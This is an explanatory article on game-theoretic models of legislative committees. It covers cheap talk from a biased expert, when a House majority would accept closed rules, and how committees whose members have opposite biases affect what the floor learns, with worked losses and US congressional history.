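# Informational theories of legislative committees and bureaucratic delegation

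## The problem of taking advice from an expert with aims of its own

Informational theories of legislative organization are game-theoretic models of a legislature that depends on committees and agencies that know more than it does and have somewhat different goals. Political scientists use them to explain who sits on committees, when a chamber gives up its right to amend a committee's bill, and how much discretion it gives an agency. In *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987) applied an economic model of advice to the US Congress, and most later work builds on theirs.

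Their example is an agriculture committee. Farm income depends partly on the subsidy Congress votes and partly on things Congress does not control, such as the weather. The committee has studied the matter and knows roughly what farmers will earn without a subsidy, which the rest of the chamber does not know. Everyone agrees that a bad year calls for a larger subsidy than a good one, but in any given year the committee wants farm income to be higher than the chamber does. So when the committee proposes a large subsidy, the other members cannot easily tell whether the year is bad or the committee would have proposed one anyway.

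Modelers treat the full legislature, called the floor, as one decision-maker, its median member. The state is the unknown fact that determines what a policy will bring about, which here is how badly farmers will do on their own. We can measure the state, *t*, by the subsidy the floor would choose if it knew everything, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The floor picks a subsidy *y*, and the outcome, *y* − *t*, is how far farm income ends up above the floor's target. The floor wants that gap to be zero, while the committee wants it to equal *b*, the committee's bias. The floor knows *b* but not *t*.

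Both sides suffer quadratic loss, (*y* − *t*)² for the floor and (*y* − *t* − *b*)² for the committee, so missing its ideal outcome by 0.2 is four times as bad for either side as missing it by 0.1. A decision-maker who is unsure of the state therefore does best to choose the average of the states it still thinks possible, and its expected loss is then the variance of those states.

### Why full honesty fails

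The committee's advice is cheap talk, meaning the committee gives up nothing by offering it, it binds nobody, and nobody can check it. The question is how much such advice can convey in equilibrium. In equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing its behavior, given what the other is doing, and the floor interprets each message correctly given how the committee actually behaves.

Suppose the committee always reported the state exactly and the floor always believed it. With a bias of 0.1 and a true state of 0.4, the committee would want a subsidy of 0.5 and could get it by reporting 0.5. The floor can anticipate this, so it stops taking reports at face value. Subtracting 0.1 from every report doesn't help, because the committee would then add 0.2 to the true state. Gilligan and Krehbiel make the general point that whatever rule the floor uses to infer an exact state from the committee's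 bill, the committee gains by proposing a bill that leads the floor to infer a false one. A lecture on the model from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of an adviser who favors military intervention and, instead of saying so, tells the president that this particular conflict is very serious.

The argument against full honesty depends on the state varying smoothly, because the expert must be able to distort a report only slightly. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, considers a case with four possible states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias of 3/16. When the state is 0, the expert claims 1/4 and misses its own target by 1/16 instead of 3/16, so full honesty fails here too. But with a bias below 1/8, even the smallest lie would leave the expert further from its target than the truth would.

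At the other extreme, the committee says the same thing whatever it knows, and the floor ignores it. Game theorists call this babbling. It is always an equilibrium, because the committee can't gain by changing a message the floor ignores. The floor sets the subsidy at 1/2, the average state, and its expected loss is the variance of a uniform variable on 0 to 1, which is 1/12, or about 0.0833.

### What a biased expert can credibly say

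In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyzed the cases between these extremes and found that in every equilibrium the expert in effect divides the range of states into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true state.

The simplest informative case has two messages, "low" for states below some cutoff *c* and "high" for states above it. On hearing "low", the floor knows only that the state lies between 0 and *c*, so it chooses the midpoint, *c*/2. On hearing "high" it chooses (1 + *c*)/2. For the committee to use the messages as intended, it must be exactly indifferent between them when the state is *c*. Its ideal subsidy at that point is *c* + *b*, which must therefore lie halfway between the two responses:

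*c* + *b* = ½ [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2], which gives *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. The committee can credibly say "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the floor responds with 0.15 or 0.65. The committee has no reason to lie. At a state of 0.2 it wants 0.3, which is nearer to 0.15 than to 0.65. At 0.35 it wants 0.45, which is nearer to 0.65. A cutoff of 0.5 would not work because the floor would respond with 0.25 or 0.75, and at a state of 0.45 the committee, wanting 0.55, would falsely report a state above 0.5.

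A uniform variable on an interval of length *L* has variance *L*²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability *L*, so each interval adds *L*³/12 to the floor's expected loss. For a bias of 0.1, the intervals have lengths 0.3 and 0.7, and the loss is (0.027 + 0.343)/12 = 0.0308. For a bias of 0.2, the cutoff moves down to 0.1, the lengths are 0.1 and 0.9, and the loss is (0.001 + 0.729)/12 = 0.0608. Advice from the first committee therefore removes about 63% of the floor's loss, and advice from the second removes about 27%.

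The lopsided intervals mean that a message in the direction the committee leans has to be vague. Otherwise, the committee would be tempted to send it even when it wasn't true. In the farm example, the floor learns a good deal about the year from a bill for a small subsidy, but rather little from a bill for a large one.

With a bias of 0.1, the committee cannot credibly send a finer message, such as "low", "middle" or "high". The same indifference condition applies at every boundary and makes each interval 4*b* longer than the one below it. Three intervals would therefore need lengths of at least 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which do not fit between 0 and 1. In general, *N* intervals fit only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. Three messages therefore require a bias below 1/12, and at 1/4 or above the committee cannot convey any information. Gilligan and Krehbiel give the floor's loss with *N* intervals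 as 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3, which reproduces the figures above when *N* = 2.

| Bias | Most the expert can credibly report | Decision-maker's expected loss | Expert's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The exact state | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | Below 0.133, from 0.133 to 0.467, or above 0.467 | 0.0159 | 0.0184 |
| 0.1 | Below or above 0.3 | 0.0308 | 0.0408 |
| 0.2 | Below or above 0.1 | 0.0608 | 0.1008 |
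| 0.25 | Nothing | 0.0833 | 0.1458 |

These losses occur in the most informative equilibrium, but there are others. Babbling is an equilibrium at every level of bias, and whenever there is an equilibrium with three messages, there is also one with two. Crawford and Sobel argued for focusing on the equilibrium with the most intervals because, under their assumptions, both sides prefer it before the expert learns the state. That gives some reason to expect it but doesn't prove that people will reach it. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) show that if players must use monotonic strategies, then under a standard regularity condition only one equilibrium survives the repeated removal of dominated strategies, and they use this result to argue for informative equilibria. Crawford and Sobel's original theorem still holds, though Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)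 "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found and fixed incorrect statements in its proof.

The bleak result for a bias of 1/4 depends heavily on the two sides having only one dimension to disagree about. Wolitzky describes an example by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods, the buyer will take at most one, and the seller always wants a sale. The buyer would not believe the seller's praise of either good on its own. But the seller can credibly say which good is better, because it doesn't matter to the seller which one the buyer picks. That comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and leaves the buyer better off too.

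Both sides are also limited by being unable to commit in advance. As Wolitzky notes, a decision-maker who could commit to a rule for responding to advice could achieve more than cheap talk allows. So could an expert who could commit to a policy of disclosure. Much of legislative procedure looks like an attempt to bind the decision-maker to such a rule.

### Informational and distributional loss

The average squared distance between the outcome and the target equals the variance of the outcome plus the squared distance between the average outcome and the target. Gilligan and Krehbiel call the variance the informational loss and the other term the distributional loss. Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017), in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, use the same division to score decisions in laboratory experiments.

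In the worked example, the floor's loss of 0.0308 is entirely informational. The floor always chooses the average of the states it thinks possible, so its errors average to zero and the loss is all variance. The committee has the same informational loss plus a distributional loss of *b*² = 0.01, because the average outcome is at the floor's target rather than the committee's. The committee's total loss is therefore the 0.0408 shown in the table.

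So the committee gains nothing on average from exaggerating, because the floor allows for it. The average subsidy is 1/2 however the committee reports. If the committee could commit to complete honesty before learning the state, its expected loss would fall from 0.0408 to 0.01. Without that commitment, it has an incentive to exaggerate once it knows the state.

If the committee instead sets the subsidy itself, the outcome is always 0.1 above the floor's target. The floor then has no informational loss and a distributional loss of 0.01, which is less than the 0.0308 it loses by keeping the final decision.

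### How a bill reaches the House floor

In the US House of Representatives, a member introduces a bill and the Speaker refers it to the standing committee that handles its subject. Most bills go no further. If the committee takes up a bill, it may hold hearings, usually rewrites the text, and votes on whether to report the bill to the full House. For most major bills, the Committee on Rules then proposes a resolution, known as a special order or special rule, that sets the time for debate and the amendments members may offer. The House votes on this resolution before considering the bill.

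Gilligan and Krehbiel trace the practice to the late nineteenth century. The Rules Committee became a standing committee in 1880, and after 1883 a simple majority could adopt a special order. The House also has an older procedure, suspension of the rules, in which a single two-thirds vote brings up a bill and passes it without floor amendments.

Under an open rule, the floor may amend the committee's bill in any way. Under a closed rule, it must choose between the bill and the status quo, the policy already in force. The models mostly use these two pure types, though many actual special orders fall between them, for instance by listing the amendments that members may offer.

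Under an open rule, the committee's bill is cheap talk in the strict sense, because the floor can discard it and write another. The text matters only for what it reveals about the state. The floor can therefore expect the losses of 0.0308 and 0.0608 under an open rule when the committee already knows the state and has a bias of 0.1 or 0.2, respectively. (Gilligan and Krehbiel assume here that the committee must report a bill, though real committees can refuse.) A closed rule makes the bill a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Gilligan and Krehbiel set out to explain why a majority would ever agree to a closed rule, given that the House itself adopts these rules by majority vote.

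### Other explanations of committees

Information is only one of the reasons political scientists have given for committees. According to the distributive theory, committees let legislators trade. Members want re-election, and their districts want different things, such as farm programs or mass transit. Members could exchange votes, but a promise to return the favor next year is hard to enforce. Weingast and Marshall (1988), in *The Industrial Organization of Congress*, argue that legislative institutions exist to enforce such bargains. If members from farm districts hold real power over farm policy, and members from cities over transit, the deal no longer depends on promises. On this view, a farm committee full of members who want large subsidies is working as intended.

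Partisan theorists think both accounts leave out the party, which assigns the committee seats. In *Legislative Leviathan*, Cox and McCubbins describe the majority party in the House as a "legislative cartel" that takes over the chamber's power to make its own rules and uses it to tilt the committee system toward the party's interests. Once the party has set the committees' jurisdictions and assigned their members, it can keep much of this advantage without pressuring them day to day. In David Rohde's related theory of conditional party government, the power of party leaders depends on how much their members agree with one another.

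The bicameral theory explains a chamber's internal organization by factors outside the chamber. Diermeier and Myerson (1999), in *Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures*, model outsiders who try to buy legislators' votes. They show that a second chamber or a presidential veto can encourage a chamber to create veto players of its own, while a single chamber that faces neither has reason to give power to a leader. Committees that can block a bill are veto players of this kind, and Battaglini and colleagues describe them as a protection against outsiders who would win consent with campaign contributions or bribes.

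These accounts disagree most sharply about who should sit on a committee. In the informational account, the floor has good reason to want members whose preferences are close to its own, since reducing a committee's bias from 0.2 to 0.1 halves the floor's loss. Krehbiel's *Information and Legislative Organization* based its case against the trading view partly on predictions about committee membership. A distributive theorist expects members with an unusually strong interest in the committee's subject, and a partisan theorist expects members who suit the majority party. More than one of these accounts can be true of different committees, or even of the same one. Gaines, Goodwin and colleagues (2019), in *The Study of Legislative Committees*, call the informational, distributive and partisan theories distinct "but not entirely incompatible", and report that dozens of published studies have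 not fully settled whether committees resemble their chambers.

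## Why a legislature would bind itself not to amend a committee's bill

A House majority could keep its right to amend any bill, but it often votes to give that right up. Gilligan and Krehbiel explain this by dropping the assumption, used for the figures in the previous section, that the committee already knows the state. In their full model, the committee has to spend resources to learn the state, and it may choose not to.

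### The order of play

The floor moves first and chooses an open or a closed rule. The committee then decides whether to specialize, that is, to learn the state at a cost *k*. The floor can see hearings and staff work, so it knows whether the committee has specialized, but not what the committee found. The committee then proposes a bill. The floor uses the bill to update its beliefs about the state, then chooses a policy that the rule allows.

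The outcome is

*x* = *p* + *w*.

In the farm example, *x* is the change in farm income, *p* is the change in subsidies, and *w* is the change in income from everything else, with every value of *w* from 0 to 1 equally likely. A low *w* means a bad year. This is the earlier example rescaled, with *w* equal to 1 − *t* and *p* equal to the subsidy *y* minus 1. The floor's ideal policy is therefore −*w*, and a floor with no information would choose −1/2, the middling subsidy.

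The floor's utility is −*x*², and the committee's is −(*x* − *b*)², minus *k* if it has specialized. One finds the equilibrium by working backward, determining first what happens to a bill under each rule, then whether the committee would choose to specialize, and finally which rule the floor should pick.

### The open rule pays the committee too little

If the committee hasn't specialized, its bill contains no information, so the floor ignores it under an open rule. The floor chooses −1/2, as it does with babbling, and expects to lose 1/12, or 0.0833. The committee expects to lose *b*² more.

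Under the open rule, a committee that has specialized sends the coarse messages described in the previous section. With a bias of 0.1, the floor's loss falls to 0.0308 and the committee's to 0.0408 plus the research cost *k*. Each side gains 0.0525 before *k* is subtracted, but the committee bears all of the cost, so it will specialize only if *k* is below 0.0525, even though the two sides together would gain 0.105. When *k* is between 0.0525 and 0.105, the committee stays ignorant, and both sides would be better off if the floor could pay it to specialize.

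The committee also gets no policy reward for specializing, because the floor aims for an outcome of zero and achieves it on average whether or not the committee specializes.

Even the research that the committee does carry out is partly wasted under the open rule. When the outcome is below 0 or above *b*, both the committee and the floor would be better off with a different policy. At a bias of 0.1, the outcome falls outside this range in 80% of cases. The committee knows the state, so it knows of a policy that both would prefer, but it cannot credibly tell the floor.

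### What the closed rule changes

Suppose the status quo is −1/2, the bias is 0.1 and the committee has specialized. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium, the closed rule works as follows.

| Income from other sources, *w* | Committee's bill | Policy adopted | Outcome, *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.1 − *w* | The bill | 0.1 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | −0.1 | The bill | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Anything between −0.5 and −0.1 | The status quo, −0.5 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
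| 0.6 to 1 | 0.1 − *w* | The bill | 0.1 |

In the top and bottom rows, the committee proposes exactly the policy it wants, and the floor can work out *w* from the bill. That was impossible under the open rule, because the committee would pad its bill, expecting the floor to cut the subsidy by 0.1. The closed rule prevents the cut, so the committee gains nothing by padding. The floor accepts the bill because the status quo is worse. When *w* is 0.1, for example, the bill puts farm income 0.1 above the floor's target, while the status quo would leave it 0.4 below.

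The committee has an incentive to mislead the floor when the status quo is already fairly good. If *w* is 0.45, the status quo gives an outcome of −0.05, which the floor prefers to the committee's 0.1, so the committee would like to present its bill as a response to a worse year. The floor guards against this by rejecting every bill between −0.5 and −0.1. When *w* is between 0.2 and 0.4, the committee then has to propose −0.1, a larger subsidy than it wants. The floor is just willing to accept this bill because the outcome will average 0.2 with it and −0.2 without it. When *w* is exactly 0.4, the committee is indifferent too, because the bill gives 0.3 and the status quo gives −0.1, both 0.2 from its ideal.

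The losses follow from the table. The committee gets exactly what it wants except in the two middle rows. Each covers a range of length 2*b*, within which the committee's miss varies evenly between 0 and 2*b*. Each row therefore adds 8*b*³/3 to its expected loss, for a total of 16*b*³/3, or 0.0053. The average outcome is now *b*, so the floor has the same informational loss plus a distributional loss of *b*²:

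floor's loss under the closed rule = 16*b*³/3 + *b*² = 0.0053 + 0.01 = 0.0153.

That is about half the 0.0308 it loses under the open rule. The informational loss falls by more than four-fifths for both sides. The floor now bears the distributional loss of 0.01 instead of the committee. The outcome lies between 0 and 0.1 in 70% of cases, up from 20%.

The closed rule also gives the committee more reason to do research. If it doesn't specialize, the floor keeps the status quo and the committee loses 0.0933. If it does, it loses 0.0053 plus *k*, so it is willing to specialize as long as *k* is no more than 0.088. Most of that gain, 0.078, comes from better-informed policy, and the remaining 0.01 comes from bringing the average outcome into line with the committee's preference.

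For costs between 0.0525 and 0.088, the committee will specialize only under a closed rule. The floor loses 0.0153 if it accepts that rule and 0.0833 if it keeps its right to amend, because the committee then knows no more than the floor does. The case for the closed rule is strongest in this range.

The committee still forgoes some worthwhile research under the closed rule. Specialization would bring the committee and the floor a combined gain of 0.156, but the committee won't specialize if the cost, *k*, exceeds 0.088. Gilligan and Krehbiel suggest that the floor could address this by paying for committee staff, which lowers *k*, or by appointing members whose views are closer to its own.

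### How much bias the floor can tolerate

As the committee's bias grows, the floor concedes more on policy under the closed rule and gets less information in return. These figures follow from Gilligan and Krehbiel's formulas, and the losses are those the floor expects if the committee specializes.

| Bias | Floor's loss, open rule | Floor's loss, closed rule | Highest cost the committee will pay, open rule | Highest cost the committee will pay, closed rule |
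|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0032 | 0.067 | 0.085 |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0153 | 0.053 | 0.088 |
| 0.15 | 0.0433 | 0.0405 | 0.040 | 0.088 |
| 0.2 | 0.0608 | 0.0827 | 0.023 | 0.081 |

When the bias *b* is between 1/12 and 1/4, the committee can send two messages under the open rule, and the floor's loss is 1/48 + *b*². Under the closed rule, the loss is 16*b*³/3 + *b*². The *b*² terms cancel, so the closed rule is better for the floor when 16*b*³/3 is less than 1/48, which means *b* is below about 0.157. Gilligan and Krehbiel call committees below this threshold moderate. With a moderate committee, the floor does at least as well under the closed rule, whatever the cost of specialization.

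Above the threshold, the floor's choice depends on *k*. With a bias of 0.16, a committee will specialize if *k* is at most 0.037 under the open rule or 0.087 under the closed rule. When *k* is below 0.037, the committee specializes under either rule, and the floor slightly prefers the open rule, losing 0.0464 instead of 0.0474. When *k* is between 0.037 and 0.087, the floor strongly prefers the closed rule, because under the open rule the committee would stay uninformed and the floor would lose 0.0833.

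The second threshold is a bias of about 0.201, where the floor's loss under the closed rule with an expert committee, 16*b*³/3 + *b*², equals the 1/12 it would lose with no information. Above this threshold, on Gilligan and Krehbiel's account, the floor should choose the open rule whatever the committee's cost of acquiring expertise.

They also find that committees beyond this point overspecialize under a closed rule. A committee with a bias of 0.22 would pay up to 0.075 to learn the state, although the committee and the floor together gain only 0.053. It pays mainly to move policy toward its own ideal, which leaves the floor 0.022 worse off than if the committee had learned nothing.

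Above a bias of 0.201, however, the formula behind these last results implies that the floor loses more than 1/12. No equilibrium can leave it that badly off if the status quo is −1/2, because a floor under a closed rule can always vote the bill down, and rejecting every bill gives it a loss of 1/12.

The formula fails because it applies only when all four rows of the first table fit within the range of *w*. With the status quo at −1/2, they fit only if the bias is at most 1/6. At a bias of 0.2, the second row would have to start at *w* = −0.1, but *w* can't be below zero. If that row is cut off at zero, the floor would no longer accept the compromise bill, because the outcome would average 0.45 with it and −0.35 without it. At a bias of 0.2, the table's closed-rule loss of 0.0827 doesn't hold for a status quo of −1/2, but it does hold for one between −0.8 and −0.6, where all four rows fit.

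The threshold of 0.157 passes this check because it is below 1/6. The threshold of 0.201 fails. Overspecialization with the status quo at −1/2 also fails, because in that case the floor can't lose from the committee's expertise. The underlying motive remains at lower levels of bias. For a committee with a bias of 0.15, about a quarter of the gain from specializing under a closed rule comes from policy rather than information.

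### Krishna and Morgan's correction

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, reached a stronger conclusion in favor of the closed rule. They studied committees whose members all share one bias and committees whose members disagree. For the first kind, they found that neither rule gets all of the committee's information into policy, but the closed rule gets more in than the open rule. They also found that this gain outweighs the floor's distributional loss however far apart the floor and the committee are. If that is right, a floor facing such a committee should never prefer the open rule on informational grounds.

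The disagreement seems to come from the choice of equilibrium. The closed-rule game has several, and the one Gilligan and Krehbiel describe isn't the most informative. In the earlier example with a bias of 0.1, the floor could accept two compromise bills, −0.3 and −0.1, instead of only −0.1. The committee would then propose −0.3 when *w* is between 0.3 and 0.5, and −0.1 when *w* is between 0.2 and 0.3. The status quo would survive only when *w* is between 0.5 and 0.6. The floor is willing to accept −0.3 because the outcome then averages 0.1, which is no further from its target than the average of −0.1 it would get from the status quo. The floor's expected loss falls from 0.0153 to 0.0113.

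At a bias of 0.2, the same change makes the closed rule, rather than the open rule, better for the floor. With the status quo at −1/2 and compromise bills at −0.1 and 0.3, the floor loses 0.0483 under the closed rule and 0.0608 under the open rule.

When the committee's bias is 1/4 or more, it can't convey any information under the open rule, so the floor loses 1/12. The floor can do no worse under the closed rule, since it can keep the status quo, and it may do better. In very good years, both sides want the subsidy cut from its middling level, and the floor can accept the committee's proposal to cut it.

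This does not prove that a real committee and floor would settle on the more informative equilibrium. Both sides prefer it before the committee learns the state, which was also Crawford and Sobel's reason for favoring the most informative equilibrium under cheap talk. But the floor must accept some intermediate bills and reject others very close to them, and both sides must understand which are which. If they settle on Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium instead, a floor facing a committee with a bias of 0.16 and a low cost of research should still keep its right to amend. I'd put more weight on the result both analyses share, that the closed rule is better for the floor when the bias is small.

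The result also depends on the committee being able to learn the state for itself. *Legislative Committees as Information Intermediaries* (Ambrus, Azevedo and colleagues, 2013) models a committee that has to get its information from a lobbyist with an agenda. The legislature chooses both the committee and the rule. The closed rule is then best when the lobbyist's bias is small or intermediate, and the open rule when it is large.

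### Why would the floor keep its promise?

All of these gains from the closed rule require the floor to choose the rule before the committee proposes its bill, and to stick to it. But the House votes on the special order only after the committee has reported its bill.

By that time, the floor has seen the bill. If the committee has followed the closed-rule equilibrium and *w* is 0.1, its bill is 0, and the floor can infer the state exactly. The floor would then want to refuse the closed rule and amend the policy to −0.1 to get its preferred outcome. A committee that expects this will not write such an informative bill. Without a credible promise not to amend, the result is the same as under the open rule, where the committee's messages are vague and it gains little from research.

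Gilligan and Krehbiel acknowledge the difficulty. They argue that the House approximates a binding promise by giving control of procedure to people who have reasons to keep that promise, and they trace how this happened in the nineteenth century.

One such transfer gave the Speaker the final decision on who may speak. Until at least 1857, members could appeal the Speaker's choice to the full House. In 1879 the House accepted a Rules Committee report stating that the choice had to be at the Speaker's discretion. Two years later, Speaker Randall refused to hear an appeal, calling the right of recognition "just as absolute in the Chair as the judgment of the Supreme Court". Later precedents favored the committee that had reported the bill. An 1889 ruling, for instance, gave the bill's manager priority over members who wanted to make motions that would normally have come first. A member with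 a hostile amendment might therefore never be recognized to offer it.

Suspension of the rules changed in a similar way. The House had long used it to take up bills out of order, after which members could usually debate and amend them. From 1868, a single motion could bring up a measure and pass it. In 1880 the House set aside two Mondays a month for suspension motions and reserved one of them for committees. Special orders from the Rules Committee then served the same purpose more flexibly.

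Gilligan and Krehbiel argue that the people who received these powers had good reason to use them in the chamber's long-term interest. Party leaders and members of the Rules Committee tended to be senior and to expect long careers, so they had reputations to protect. They also tended to be ideologically moderate. Precedents and standing rules also made it harder for a majority that disliked a particular bill to change the procedure immediately.

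This explains why breaking the promise is inconvenient, but a majority can still break it by voting down a special order. The argument is incomplete without a reason for the majority to care about what happens to later bills.

If the committee's bias is 0.1, the floor gains most from breaking its promise when the committee proposes the compromise bill of −0.1. The floor then expects an outcome of 0.2 and could reduce its loss by 0.04 by amending the bill. If amending it led to open rules on all later bills, the floor would lose an extra 0.0155 on each of them. Keeping the promise is therefore worthwhile if the floor gives each bill at least 72% as much weight as the one before it. If the committee would also stop specializing, the floor would lose an extra 0.068 on each later bill, and a weight of 37% would be enough. A chamber that deals with a committee several times a year could plausibly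 meet either condition.

However, individual legislators retire, and a member in a final term has no future bills to protect. If everyone left at the same time, the last group would break the promise, the committee would anticipate this, and cooperation could break down from the last period backward. *Commitment, Deference, and Legislative Institutions* (Diermeier 1995) shows that overlapping generations of legislators can prevent this. Under majority rule, a chamber that always contains members who expect to stay can sustain its norms even though every member eventually leaves. This is a better answer than delegation alone because it explains why the majority would keep respecting the arrangement. The result depends on members caring enough about future policy, and it shows that cooperation is possible without showing that the House has achieved it.

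### Whether the House has behaved this way

Gilligan and Krehbiel's theory implies that closed rules should be most valuable when members are least sure what a policy will do. They argue that the late nineteenth century was such a time, because the economy was changing quickly and Congress had far more to deal with. Members introduced 37,409 bills between 1871 and 1881, and 81,060 between 1891 and 1901. Restrictive procedures spread over roughly the same period. But as they concede, the party system was changing too, and more members were making a career of Congress. Stronger parties make restrictive rules easier to impose, so the timing fits the informational theory but gives little reason to prefer it to a partisan one. A chamber with so many bills to consider might also restrict amendments just to save time.

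For 42 years, the Ways and Means Committee received closed rules for its tax bills. This ended in the mid-1970s, when the committee had become larger, more liberal and more junior, and its chairman had become somewhat unpredictable. Gilligan and Krehbiel read the closed rules as a reward for good work, which the House withdrew when the good work stopped. Krishna and Morgan's result implies that the committee becoming more liberal would not by itself have been a reason to withdraw the rules, as long as its members shared one bias and still knew their subject. The loss of expertise would therefore have to explain most of the change.

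The House used all three of the model's levers when it dealt with energy policy later in the 1970s. Several sessions of Congress had ended without a national energy law, despite wide agreement that the country needed one. The House then set up an Ad Hoc Committee on Energy and gave it special staff, which lowered the cost of expertise. Its members were more moderate than those of many committees that had been fighting over the subject. The special order for its bill allowed only amendments that the Ad Hoc Committee itself had offered. Congress passed the legislation. Because the House changed the staff, the membership and the rule together, the episode can't show how much the restriction on amendments contributed.

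## Committees whose members have opposite biases

An agriculture committee may include a member from a farm district who wants larger subsidies than the floor does and a member from a city who wants smaller ones. If both know the state of the world, the floor can compare what they tell it. *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules with a Heterogeneous Committee* (1989), by Gilligan and Krehbiel, works out how much the floor gains from this comparison.

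The state *t* is again the floor's ideal subsidy, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The farm member wants a subsidy of *t* + *b* and the city member wants *t* − *b*. Both know *t* exactly, and they report at the same time. Modelers call such a committee heterogeneous.

### When the floor ignores conflicting reports

Under the open rule, suppose the floor believes the two members when they agree. When they disagree, it treats their reports as uninformative and chooses 1/2, as it would with no advice. A member who expects the other to be honest must therefore either tell the truth and get *t* or contradict the other member and get 1/2.

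With a bias *b* of 0.1, the farm member wants 0.3 when the state is 0.2. Telling the truth gives 0.2, which is 0.1 too low, and contradicting the city member gives 0.5, which is 0.2 too high. The city member wants 0.1 and would like 0.5 even less, so both tell the truth. If the state is 0.4, however, the farm member wants 0.5 and can get it by contradicting the city member. The farm member gains by lying when the state is within 2*b* below 1/2, and the city member does when it is within 2*b* above. The floor therefore learns the state exactly if it is below 0.3 or above 0.7. Otherwise it learns only that the state is between 0.3 and 0.7, and it chooses 1/2.

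In that middle range the floor's error is uniformly distributed between −2*b* and 2*b*, so its expected loss is 16*b*³/3. At a bias of 0.1 this is 0.0053, about a sixth of the 0.0308 it loses with one expert. At 0.2 the members reveal only states below 0.1 or above 0.9, and the loss is 0.0427, compared with 0.0608 for one expert. At a bias of 1/4 the middle range covers every state, and the floor gains nothing from having the two members.

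Under the closed rule, the farm member writes the bill and the city member can only make a speech about it. The floor passes the bill if the speech supports it and otherwise keeps the status quo. With the status quo at 1/2 and a bias of 0.1, the farm member gets its ideal subsidy when the state is below 0.4 or above 0.8. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the status quo survives because each member opposes any change the other wants. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the farm member has to compromise. At a state of 0.7, for example, the farm member wants 0.8 and the city member wants 0.6. The farm member proposes 0.7, which the city member likes as much as the status quo of 0.5.

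The floor's loss under this rule is 16*b*³/3 + *b*²(1 − 8*b*), or 0.0073 at a bias of 0.1. About half of that loss is distributional, because the farm member's control of the bill pushes the average outcome 0.06 above the floor's target. The second term is positive when *b* is below 1/8 and negative above it, so the floor should prefer the open rule when its experts are mildly opposed and the closed rule when they are strongly opposed. Gilligan and Krehbiel found the reverse for a committee whose members share a single bias.

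### A response that punishes either liar

Krishna and Morgan showed that under the open rule, the floor can get the whole truth from two members with opposite biases if its response to conflicting reports depends on what each member said.

Suppose the bias is 0.1, the farm member reports 0.5 and the city member reports 0.4. If only one of them has lied, the state is either 0.4 or 0.5.

- If it is 0.4, the farm member lied. It wants 0.5, and honesty would have brought it 0.4, so any subsidy between 0.4 and 0.6 would reward the lie.
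- If it is 0.5, the city member lied. It wants 0.4, and honesty would have brought it 0.5, so any subsidy between 0.3 and 0.5 would reward the lie.

A subsidy of 0.3 rewards neither member for lying, so the floor doesn't have to work out who lied. If the farm member lied, it ends up 0.2 from its target instead of 0.1. If the city member lied, it ends up 0.1 below its target instead of 0.1 above, so it gains nothing.

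The same method works for other reports. If the farm member's report *f* is higher than the city member's report *c*, the floor can choose the lower of *c* and *f* − 2*b*. If *f* is less than 2*b*, that subsidy would be negative, so the floor can choose *c* + 2*b* instead. If the farm member's report is lower, any subsidy between the two reports works, because neither member wants to push policy in that direction. A member who expects the other to be honest then never gains by lying, and the floor's loss is zero.

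Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) show in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* that, in general, full revelation is possible if and only if the floor has a response to every pair of conflicting reports that rewards neither expert. With biases of *b* and −*b* and states from 0 to 1, such a response always exists if *b* is at most 1/4. If *b* is larger, the floor cannot punish some pairs of conflicting reports, because it would need a subsidy below 0 or above 1.

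Under the closed rule the floor can only accept the bill or keep the status quo, so it can't tailor its response. If the status quo is 0.5 and the state is 0.55, the city member wants 0.45 and prefers the status quo to the floor's ideal. The member can get the status quo just by objecting to the bill. Krishna and Morgan show that no equilibrium under the closed rule fully reveals the state. In the best one they find, the floor gets exactly what it wants unless the state is within 2*b* of the status quo, and its loss is 4*b*³/3.

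| Floor's expected loss | Open rule, bias 0.1 | Closed rule, bias 0.1 | Open rule, bias 0.2 | Closed rule, bias 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilligan and Krehbiel | 0.0053 | 0.0073 | 0.0427 | 0.0187 |
| Krishna and Morgan | 0 | 0.0013 | 0 | 0.0107 |

Battaglini and colleagues calculated these predictions to test them in the laboratory. The figure of 0.0187 comes from Gilligan and Krehbiel's formula for the closed rule, which at a bias of 0.2 holds only if the status quo is between 0.2 and 0.4. With the status quo at 1/2, the range of compromise bills extends past the highest possible state, and the same equilibrium gives a loss of about 0.0203, which doesn't change the ranking of the two rules.

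The two analyses therefore lead to opposite conclusions about procedure at a bias of 0.2. The floor should give up its right to amend according to Gilligan and Krehbiel's figures, but keep it according to Krishna and Morgan's. Both analyses describe equilibria of the same game.

### Would the floor really respond that way?

Krehbiel (2001), in *Plausibility of Signals by a Heterogeneous Committee*, replied that the new equilibrium is much less plausible as an account of signaling than the earlier ones. The example above suggests why. The floor can't commit to a punishment in advance, so 0.3 has to be the subsidy it thinks best after hearing the reports. When two people who both know the state report 0.4 and 0.5, the floor must therefore conclude that the right subsidy is, on average, 0.3. The equilibrium concept allows this. Honest experts never disagree, so disagreement has probability zero,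 and the rules for updating beliefs don't restrict what the floor may think after such an event.

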